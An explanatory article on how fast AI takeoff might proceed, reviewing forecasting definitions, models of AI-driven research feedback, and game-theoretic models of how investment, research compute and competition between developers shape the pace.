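# How racing, investment and agreements change the speed of AI takeoff

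## What takeoff speed is, and what it means to say that people choose it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human AI researchers to far surpassing people in nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff speed is how quickly capability rises during that period, and forecasters usually state it as the time between two named milestones. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic account, in which takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. On his scale, which AI Impacts reproduces, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Recent forecasts give most of their probability to the moderate range, so people who debate "slow" and "fast" takeoff today mostly mean years and months.

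Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2023, gives several reasons why the length of takeoff matters in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Safety researchers get less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Progress also has less time to spread around the world, which raises the chance that a single company or state gains enough of an advantage to dominate the rest.

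Takeoff speed is partly endogenous, an economist's term for something that the participants in a system help to determine. Developers decide how many chips to buy and how much of their research to hand over to AI systems, and governments can restrict both. Between 2018 and 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued over whether takeoff would be slow or fast, mainly by asking what the technology and its historical precedents imply. Much later writing followed them in treating the speed as a fact to predict.

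### Compute, training and AI that does AI research

Compute is the field's shorthand for computing resources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for the processing power, hardware and capacity that developers need to build and run AI systems. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Developers also use compute for experiments, which are trial runs that show which changes improve a model.

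Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a system able to do AI research can run many copies at once. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation by Davidson. Suppose training takes 10³² operations over four months, the developer then uses a tenth of that computing power to run AI researchers, and each one needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. The developer could run 100 million of them. Davidson guesses that by then it would take about 4 million researcher-years to double the efficiency of AI software. Dividing that by 100 million researchers gives a doubling time of two weeks, but he estimates about a month, compared with roughly two years for human researchers at the time he wrote.

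Better AI does more of the research, and the research produces better AI sooner. People disagree about how much this feedback loop speeds up progress. Copies of an AI can write code and propose experiments, but they cannot shorten a training run that takes months, and 100 million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend much of their time waiting for access.

### Four quantities that people confuse

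Takeoff speed usually refers to the time between two AI milestones, whereas a timeline is the date at which AI reaches one. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, covers the time until AI automates research and leaves out the time from there to superintelligence, which its author calls takeoff. The term is often used more loosely. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, use "AI takeoff" for the arrival of full automation, which is an event with a date.

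Takeoff speed can also be measured by the maximum rate of progress. Of two takeoffs that each last three years, one might proceed evenly while the other makes nearly all its progress in the last three months. Institutions that could cope with the first might fail in the second. Davidson suggests 20% annual growth of the world economy as a rate at which people would struggle to keep up with events. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to count how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world would make in one calendar year. She describes two views on which AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. On the "fast" view, superhuman AI follows within months and then takes only days to months to develop technology that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow"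 view, the feedback loop has to wait until machines also automate the physical work of making chips and data centers, so the same transformation takes years.

Continuity is the absence of large sudden jumps, so that each system is only somewhat stronger than the last. Continuous progress can still be fast. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no gaps but is too steep to ski down safely. Cotra likewise expects that, even on the fast view, AI's cognitive ability would rise smoothly from 2026 through 2029, though people outside the AI companies would see an abrupt change.

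It is easy to slow one of these quantities while speeding up another. Consider two imaginary paths that both finish takeoff in January 2032, after four equal steps of capability. On the early path, takeoff starts in January 2028 and lasts four years, at one step a year. On the late path, it starts in January 2031 and lasts one year, at four steps a year. The late path's takeoff is a quarter as long and four times as steep, even though its AI is weaker until the end and an observer in 2030 would call it the slow path.

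Suppose the late path came about because a rule held AI back for three years and then lapsed. The rule would have delayed the start of takeoff without delaying its end, removing three years in which people could have worked with systems near their own level. This could happen through a compute overhang, in which chips pile up unused during the delay.

It is not settled whether late starts and fast takeoffs go together. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, early arrival tends to come with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo doubts this and partly expects the reverse, because more compute will have accumulated if AI arrives late. Davidson's work contains both patterns. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he defines as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) is easier to build than expected,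 takeoff is faster. But for any given difficulty, a faster takeoff means that AGI comes later, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up research.

### Three working definitions

Anyone who wants to measure takeoff has to pick a start and a finish. Three choices have shaped the literature.

| Definition | Start | Finish | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2018) | World output doubles over a complete four-year interval | World output doubles within one year | Slow if the four-year doubling comes first, fast if it does not |
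| Davidson (2023) | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of them | Years between the two |
| Kokotajlo's group (2025–26) | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | Months or years between the two |

Christiano's test concerns the order of events and doesn't specify how many years a takeoff lasts. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The idea is that in a slow takeoff, AI has a moderate effect on the economy for years before it has an enormous one. Davidson turns this into a ratio between successive doubling times, and calls a takeoff slow if the ratio is 2 or less and fast if it is 4 or more. By his figures, every doubling of world output since 1913 had a ratio below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, so a fast takeoff in this sense would be a sharper acceleration than the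 industrial revolution.

The objection to the test is that output can be a poor guide to what AI can do. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the field overrates GDP as a measure of both. Davidson accepts much of this, including that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. In his own growth model, even unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology are held fixed.

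Davidson's preferred measure is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. "Automate" means that there are enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. In his simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median rises to 4.3 years if the measure covers tasks in software and hardware research instead of the general economy. The simulations are the same, but AI reaches 20% of the research tasks earlier because the model allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Neither median includes the time from AGI to superintelligence, for which Davidson's best guess is less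 than a year.

The AI Futures Project tries to measure something closer to that further step. It defines takeoff as the time between two milestones, the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. The first is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding systems. The second is AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To test for the second, the group asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Between the milestones, AI has to acquire what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This definition stays close to the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders would find it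 hard to apply because both the Automated Coder and the research it speeds up are inside a company.

The same events can be slow under one definition and fast under another. Suppose AI takes eight years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, which is longer than four in five of Davidson's simulated takeoffs. For the first three years, regulation and cautious employers keep it out of most workplaces. AI's output then quadruples every year, from 0.25 to 1, 4, 16, 64 and then 256, while the rest of the world economy stays at 100. Total output rises from about 100 to 164 over the first four of those years, and from 164 to 356 in the fifth. Because it more than doubles in one year without first having doubled over any four-year period, this eight-year takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a similar case, in which the part of the economy that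 runs on AI grows steadily but is too small to notice until it is about to overtake everything else.

Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and points out that AI capabilities could also rise very quickly but change the economy slowly, if regulations and safety concerns kept AI out of use for decades. The distinction matters a lot for policy, because a licensing rule for AI doctors might slow the impact without affecting the research loop inside AI companies.

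### Who does the choosing

"Takeoff speed is a choice" can mean that human action in general affects it. This is the weakest reading and the best supported. Davidson's model takes rising human investment in chips, research and training runs as an input, so a different investment path produces a different takeoff. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now treat deliberate slowdown separately from the technology. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) states explicitly that their dates assume the world goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for some slowdown, though some of the forecasters were assuming none. A forecast that assumes no slowdown gives an upper limit on speed and doesn't predict how much people will choose to slow down.

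A stronger reading is that actors could change the speed by coordinating. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen describes the aim in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Delaying superintelligence and lengthening its development are different changes, and a deal could achieve one without the other. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation and says it is not a prediction. The scenario gives reasons to think a deal would work if governments made one, but these are not evidence that they will.

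A plan needs the most demanding reading, in which the company, agency or government that writes it can change the speed by its own actions. Evidence that human action matters does not show that any one of them can do this. Drivers collectively cause a traffic jam, and staggered working hours might clear it, but a driver who stays home for the morning will not notice any difference on the road. An AI developer with close rivals may be in the same position. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year while its rivals continue at their old pace, it delays the world's most advanced AI by about three months.

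An actor can speed up takeoff alone more easily than it can slow it down, because the fastest developer sets the frontier and can advance it without anyone's agreement. So a single actor may well be able to shorten takeoff but not lengthen it. An actor can't tell from a forecast of takeoff speed whether it is in this position. Sarma and colleagues argue that, for AI forecasts in general, decisionmakers can learn little from the probability of an event about whether their own actions would change it. To find out, an actor planning to slow down would have to know how far behind the next developer is, how much that developer learns by copying, and whether that developer would slow down too.

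## How much of the speed is technical and how much depends on inputs people control

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the simplest formula for the speed of takeoff:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Takeoff is fast when optimization power grows quickly, when recalcitrance is low, or both.

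Recalcitrance depends mostly on the technology, but optimization power depends on people's decisions from the start. Early on, all the effort comes from people, and companies and governments decide how many researchers to pay and how many chips to buy. Later the AI does more of the work, and after a point Bostrom calls the "crossover", it does most of it. Even then, someone has to run the AI on research, using chips that could be serving customers, so optimization power never becomes purely technical. The ratio is hard to use for forecasting because neither term has a natural unit. Later models replace both terms with quantities researchers can at least try to measure.

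### Research effort that feeds on itself

The most important of these quantities is software efficiency, roughly how much useful AI work a developer gets from a given stock of chips. Research raises software efficiency, and once AI does the research, higher efficiency also leads to more research, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against this feedback loop.

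*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two forces with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. If the doublings instead take two papers, then three, then four and a half, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months. Mathematically, if that pattern continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months.

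The two cases differ in whether the work required for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two. The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done on the problem so far) doubles once. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but a workforce twice as large finishes it in the same time, so growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, they get longer and progress slows.

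By the definition of *r*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is 35% longer when *r* is 0.7 and 37% shorter when *r* is 3. Eth and Davidson work through both cases, starting from one doubling a month. When *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. When *r* is 0.7, they take 41 days, 55 days, 74 days and 100 days, which still adds up to a roughly thirtyfold improvement in just under a year. That is perhaps comparable to the total yearly progress of leading AI systems when they wrote, so a loop that fades can still be fast for its first year.

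### What the estimates of *r* rest on

Nobody has measured *r* for AI that does its own research, because no such AI existed when researchers made the estimates below. They instead compared how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of human researchers grew. The best data come from computer vision, where the research institute Epoch AI put *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates for neighboring fields that are less relevant to today's AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements in capability as well as efficiency, Eth and Davidson give a best guess for *r* of between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

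In August 2025, the research organization Forethought published a more detailed estimate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the computer vision figure and adjust it five times.

| Consideration | Median *r* after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
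| Developers also improve models after training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the available hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by about 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The estimate of 1.2 has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates. The adjustments behind it are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, and several rest on a single rough comparison. The drop from 3 to 1.7, for instance, comes from replacing Epoch's 9-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16-month figure, because OpenAI's method held the level of capability fixed.

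Two of the steps have nothing to do with the difficulty of AI research itself. The median falls from 4 to 1.7 because Davidson and Houlden assume that the supply of chips stops growing. Past researchers had more chips every year, so part of the apparent return on their effort may have come from hardware that somebody bought for them. So even this estimate, the most technical-looking number in the debate, depends on an assumption about investment.

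The returns parameter governs whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the length of takeoff also depends on how fast the loop runs at the start. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labor. They estimate that software would improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The speedup is smaller than the increase in labor because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and all need chips for experiments. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* likewise argues that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated the research.

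The same frictions also weaken the feedback. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* combines the penalty for parallel work with the share of research input that comes from labor. At their median settings *p* is 0.3, and with an *r* of 1.2 each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. Most of the speed in their median case comes from the initial jump and very little from later acceleration.

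They give a 60% probability that the loop packs at least three years of AI progress into one year, and 20% that it packs in at least ten. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress from hardware and software combined. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The scenario also deliberately leaves out human choices to pause to understand a new system, make it safe or assess legal risk.

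### Models that let investment change

Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, covers more of the economy and treats money as a variable. It tracks effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Effective compute rises when developers spend more on chips, when chips get cheaper and when software improves. Each of these speeds up once investors notice what AI can do, and again when AI takes over some of the research. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them. The length of takeoff then depends on how fast developers can achieve that increase.

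Davidson ran the model with and without AI's contribution to research and found that the contribution shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The model's takeoffs of under a year also required developers to increase spending on training runs rapidly, which they could do by using a larger fraction of the world's existing chips.

The model's estimates are now dated, though its structure has held up better. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents the model, gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could fully automate cognitive work and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with 2.9 years in Davidson's report. Forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates, and AI companies have spent heavily sooner than Davidson expected.

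The AI Futures Model, the most detailed successor, has three stages. AI first automates coding and then acquires research taste. In the last stage, automated research improves AI until it reaches superintelligence. Effective compute drives all three stages, and the length of takeoff is especially sensitive to how much research taste AI gains each time effective compute doubles. If that gain is large enough, better taste alone makes each round of improvement faster than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations with the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025.

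The model's forecasts vary widely. In the versions published as of late October 2026, median times from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI ranged from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In December 2025, Lifland's median simulation took 5 years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, while his own overall judgment was 2 years. Changes in modeling alone can also shift the results by years. The AI Futures Project reports that the December 2025 version put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor, in large part because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point.

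Much of this uncertainty is technical, and results from a simpler model support that. METR's timelines model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. When METR varied the 8 parameters one at a time, the date of 99% automation changed most with how steeply the returns to software work diminish and how slowly automation follows from increases in effective compute. The other parameters had modest effects. This is decent evidence that forecasters' disagreements are mostly about technology. It is weaker evidence about policy, because METR varied each input only over the range that the forecaster already thought likely. A rule that cut AI research to a tenth of its usual level would fall outside any range based on current trends.

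### What a cut in research buys

Seeing the effect of such a cut requires a model that explicitly includes the developer's choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, provides one. Its numbers describe an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of how any real developer would perform.

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. It grows according to

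d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, *x* is the research share (the fraction of compute used to make more capable models), and φ(*F*) is research productivity, which rises with capability because better models do better research. Gan assumes productivity rises tenfold during takeoff and compute doubles every six months. The square root represents diminishing returns, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress.

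The time that takeoff requires at any constant research share follows in three steps. Set compute to 1 at the start. Because *K* doubles every 6 months, √*K* doubles every 12, so √*K* equals 2^(*t*/12), with *t* in months. Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(*F*) puts everything about the technology on the left and everything about compute on the right:

d*F*/φ(*F*) = √*x* × 2^(*t*/12) d*t*

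Next, add up both sides from the beginning of takeoff to the end. The left side becomes a fixed number, the total amount of research that the technology demands. The right side becomes √*x* × (12/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1), where *T* is the length of takeoff. Finally, compare two research shares. The technology demands the same total for both, so the two right-hand sides must be equal, and

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(*x*₀/*x*) × (2^(*T*₀/12) − 1)

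where *x*₀ and *T*₀ are the share and the length in a reference case.

In Gan's reference case, takeoff lasts 18 months with half of all compute in research. If the developer cuts that share to 25%, takeoff lengthens by about four months, to 12 × log₂(1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1)) ≈ 22.1 months.

The main reason is that the developer's compute keeps growing during takeoff. It reaches 8 times its starting level after 18 months and nearly 13 times after 22 months, and a quarter of the larger stock is about 80% as much as half of the smaller one. The square root also reduces the delay. If progress were proportional to research compute instead, the same cut would lengthen takeoff to 23.4 months. If the square root still applied but the stock of chips stayed constant, takeoff would lengthen to 25.5 months. Halving the share would double the time only if progress were proportional to research compute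 and the stock of chips stayed constant.

Larger cuts run into the same problem.

| Research share | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months |
| 7.7% | 30 months |
| 3.4% | 36 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months |

To double the length of takeoff, the developer has to cut the research share by more than nine-tenths. In this formula, each halving of the share adds at most six months, because compute doubles in that time and makes up for the cut. This limit depends only on how fast the stock of chips grows, which people also control, and not on the assumed productivity of research or the square root. If compute doubled every 20 months, halving the research share would add about six months instead of four.

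Keeping the research share at a constant 25% adds four months, but nearly all of them come in the first half of the capability scale, while systems are weaker. The second half takes 3.3 months, compared with 2.9 in the reference case, because research has become so productive by then. A developer that waited until the halfway point and then halved its research share would stretch the second half to 4 months, though it would delay the finish by only about one month overall. Early months may still be valuable for safety research, but a modest, steady cut adds little time with the most capable systems.

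These results depend on Gan's assumption that research progress scales with the square root of compute. Interviews conducted for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, suggest that research might respond even less to compute. Davidson and Houlden report that the AI researchers interviewed expected to work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute, compared with 68% under Gan's assumption. Using the interviewees' estimate in the arrival formula reduces the effect of halving the research share to a little over two months. But the interviewees were imagining human teams that lose chips and keep their staff. AIs that do research run on the same chips as their experiments, so a developer that cuts research compute late in takeoff also loses workers.

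### Sorting the inputs

The quantities in these models can be divided according to who or what determines them.

| Quantity | Set mainly by | Value in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | Technology | 0.4 to 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden) |
| Gain from running more researchers in parallel | Technology | 30 times as many gives about 2.8 times the progress (Davidson and Houlden) |
| Dependence on compute for experiments | Technology | Half of research input (Davidson and Houlden) |
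| Productivity gained from better models | Technology | Tenfold over takeoff (Gan) |
| Investment in chips | People | Compute doubles every six months (Gan) or stays constant (Davidson and Houlden) |
| Research share | People | 50% at full speed (Gan) |
| Number of projects | People | Three (Gan) |
| Secrecy | People | Private findings, or immediate publication (Gan) |

How much AI progress depends on experiments is the most disputed of the technical quantities. If AI researchers need large experiments to find out what works, the people who control the chips control the pace, however many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect this constraint to weaken. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained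 with less than a thousandth of the compute. Some improvements, such as better prompting, need few chips. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first reason may not hold if the leading systems keep growing, because experiments on small models would become less informative and useful experiments might need as much compute as before.

Training each new model takes months, which is another possible bottleneck. Eth and Davidson expect this to slow the loop without stopping it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs instead of making models larger. Developers choose whether to do this, so the technical and human inputs are again hard to separate.

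The number of projects affects speed in two ways. Competition changes how much compute each developer puts into research, which the next section covers. The number of projects also affects what share of the world's chips each one has. With Davidson and Houlden's median settings, tripling all of a project's research compute makes its software improve about 1.9 times as fast. If three equal developers merged, their joint project would therefore be faster than any of them had been alone, unless they agreed to hold it back. A single joint project proposed for safety reasons would also be capable of faster progress.

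Secrecy slows the field as a whole because developers have to rediscover what others already know instead of building on published findings, but it may preserve the leader's advantage. None of the models above includes a measured value for how much work is duplicated this way.

### If returns are very high

A skeptic would be partly right to argue that human inputs hardly matter because, if *r* is far enough above 1, AI progress will be so fast that no realistic cut in research will delay it much. The models show when this argument holds.

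A developer's research compute affects how long software takes to improve a thousandfold, which is ten doublings. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling last 11 days. If *r* then stays constant, halving all of the developer's research compute, including the chips that run its AI researchers, makes every doubling take about 1.5 times as long at their median settings. They do not report this case, but the results below follow from their equations.

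| Returns and initial speed-up | Ten doublings at full speed | With half the research compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.4, 8 times | 22 months | 34 months | 11 months |
| *r* = 1.2, 8 times | 3.2 months | 4.9 months | 1.7 months |
| *r* = 3.6, 8 times | 2.1 months | 3.2 months | 1.1 months |
| *r* = 3.6, 32 times | 16 days | 24 days | 8 days |

The cut lengthens the process by the same proportion in every row. High returns make the process very short, so lengthening it by half adds little time, but they don't make research less sensitive to compute. Similarly, in Gan's formula, if takeoff at full speed lasted one month instead of 18 months, halving the research share would add 12 days.

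The initial speed-up matters at least as much as the returns. Raising *r* from 1.2 to 3.6 shortens the ten doublings by about a third, while raising the speed-up from 8 to 32 shortens them by three quarters. The objection is therefore strongest when both are near the top of their ranges, and it also requires software to be far enough from its limits for the process to continue. Davidson and Houlden give about a 10% probability to at least ten years of progress in four months or less, which is roughly the region where halving inputs would add only weeks. They assume constant compute, so continued investment in chips would raise that probability. It should also be higher if experiments need few chips, and lower if they need many.

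Even in that region, the conclusion holds only for moderate cuts in research compute. A 99% cut would stretch the 16 days in the last row to about eight months. A developer is unlikely to make that cut alone while it has rivals, but the obstacle would be its incentives rather than the technology.

People can also control the pace by means other than the supply of inputs. Suppose a rule required a month of safety testing after each doubling of software efficiency, before AI researchers could use the improved system. Ten doublings would then take at least ten months at any value of *r*. Unlike the time gained by cutting inputs, this delay doesn't shrink as research gets faster. Enforcing the rule would require inspectors to measure efficiency inside the company, which is much harder than counting chips, and a developer could try to make each step larger.

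Eth and Davidson consider a looser version in which people respond to the speed itself. They compare it to the COVID-19 pandemic. In many countries, each infected person infected about one other person on average for long periods, because people took precautions when cases rose and dropped them when cases fell. Forecasters had expected the average to be either above one, so that cases exploded, or below one, so that the disease died out. AI progress could similarly hover around steady exponential growth if governments and companies added restrictions when it accelerated and removed them when it slowed. But people had weeks to notice a rise in COVID-19 cases and respond. With doublings every three days, the restrictions would have to be in place before the loop began.

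## How competition between developers sets the pace

A developer that slows down gives up some advantage to its rivals, and the models in this section estimate how much. In a simple example, three identical companies each expect to be worth 100 if no AI catastrophe occurs. One of them could finish takeoff a month earlier, gaining 1 from earlier revenue and 4 from customers taken from the other two. Doing so would also add three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three.

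By speeding up, the company gains 5 and loses 3, so it does, even though the three companies together gain only 1 and lose 9. The other two face the same calculation and speed up as well. Nobody gets ahead, so the gains of 4 cancel out, and each company is left with a gain of 1 from earlier revenue and a loss of 9 from the danger that all three have added. All of them would have preferred to stay slow together, but a company that now slows down alone loses 5 and gets back only 3.

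The company speeds up because it keeps the whole gain of 5 from arriving early but bears only a third of the added danger, a loss of 3 out of 9. If speeding up won no customers from rivals, the gain would be only 1, which is less than the company's loss of 3. The company would also have no reason to speed up if it had to bear the whole loss of 9.

### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of competition between AI developers. The model covers safety effort rather than the length of takeoff, but in it a team that skimps on precautions finishes sooner.

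In one model of an AI race, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the others. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capabilities differ so much that lowering *s* rarely changes which team wins.

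Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. In return it accepts a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the two amounts are equal:

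*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and enmity are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60%.

Information about capabilities usually makes things worse. For an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
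|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore takes full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity. This suggests that the distance to the nearest rival matters at least as much as the number of rivals. Although private information is safer in other cases, public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

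### Racing toward something nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. In the model, each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical market size, but above that size firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

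Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, according to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. Suppose the first AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise earns its developer 40. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2 to a firm, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, with the same risk, a firm that stays out expects to lose 30, while a firm that achieves AGI first expects to lose only 2.

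*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using real options theory, which concerns when to make an irreversible investment. It describes a "suicide region" in which rivals rush to deploy a technology with a negative expected value. They deploy earlier than a planner acting for society would, and the loss to society grows with the damage a catastrophe would cause.

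In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI less dangerous below the critical market size and more dangerous above it. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. In such a market, a compute cap could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

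Rivalry can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that an advantage to moving first can lead companies to deploy too early, but that companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. This finding is about product releases, however, and a company that delays a release can continue its research at full speed.

### When two companies can hold back

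In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, but real companies can watch each other and respond, which gives them a way to sustain restraint without a contract. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

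A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. A firm that slows alone from full speed to the pace of the threshold gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If both firms slow, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. The outcome depends on how these two losses compare with the effective hazard, which is the danger of racing expressed as a constant rate.

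If the effective hazard is below the smaller cost, firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above the larger cost, pacing is self-sustaining, and a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. If it is between the two costs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing and pacing can then each be self-sustaining, although both firms would do better by pacing.

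In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the threshold rises at half of full speed, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead can wait for its rival to catch up, and if the rival then paces too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing immediately. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it makes the leader race when it expects no cooperation.

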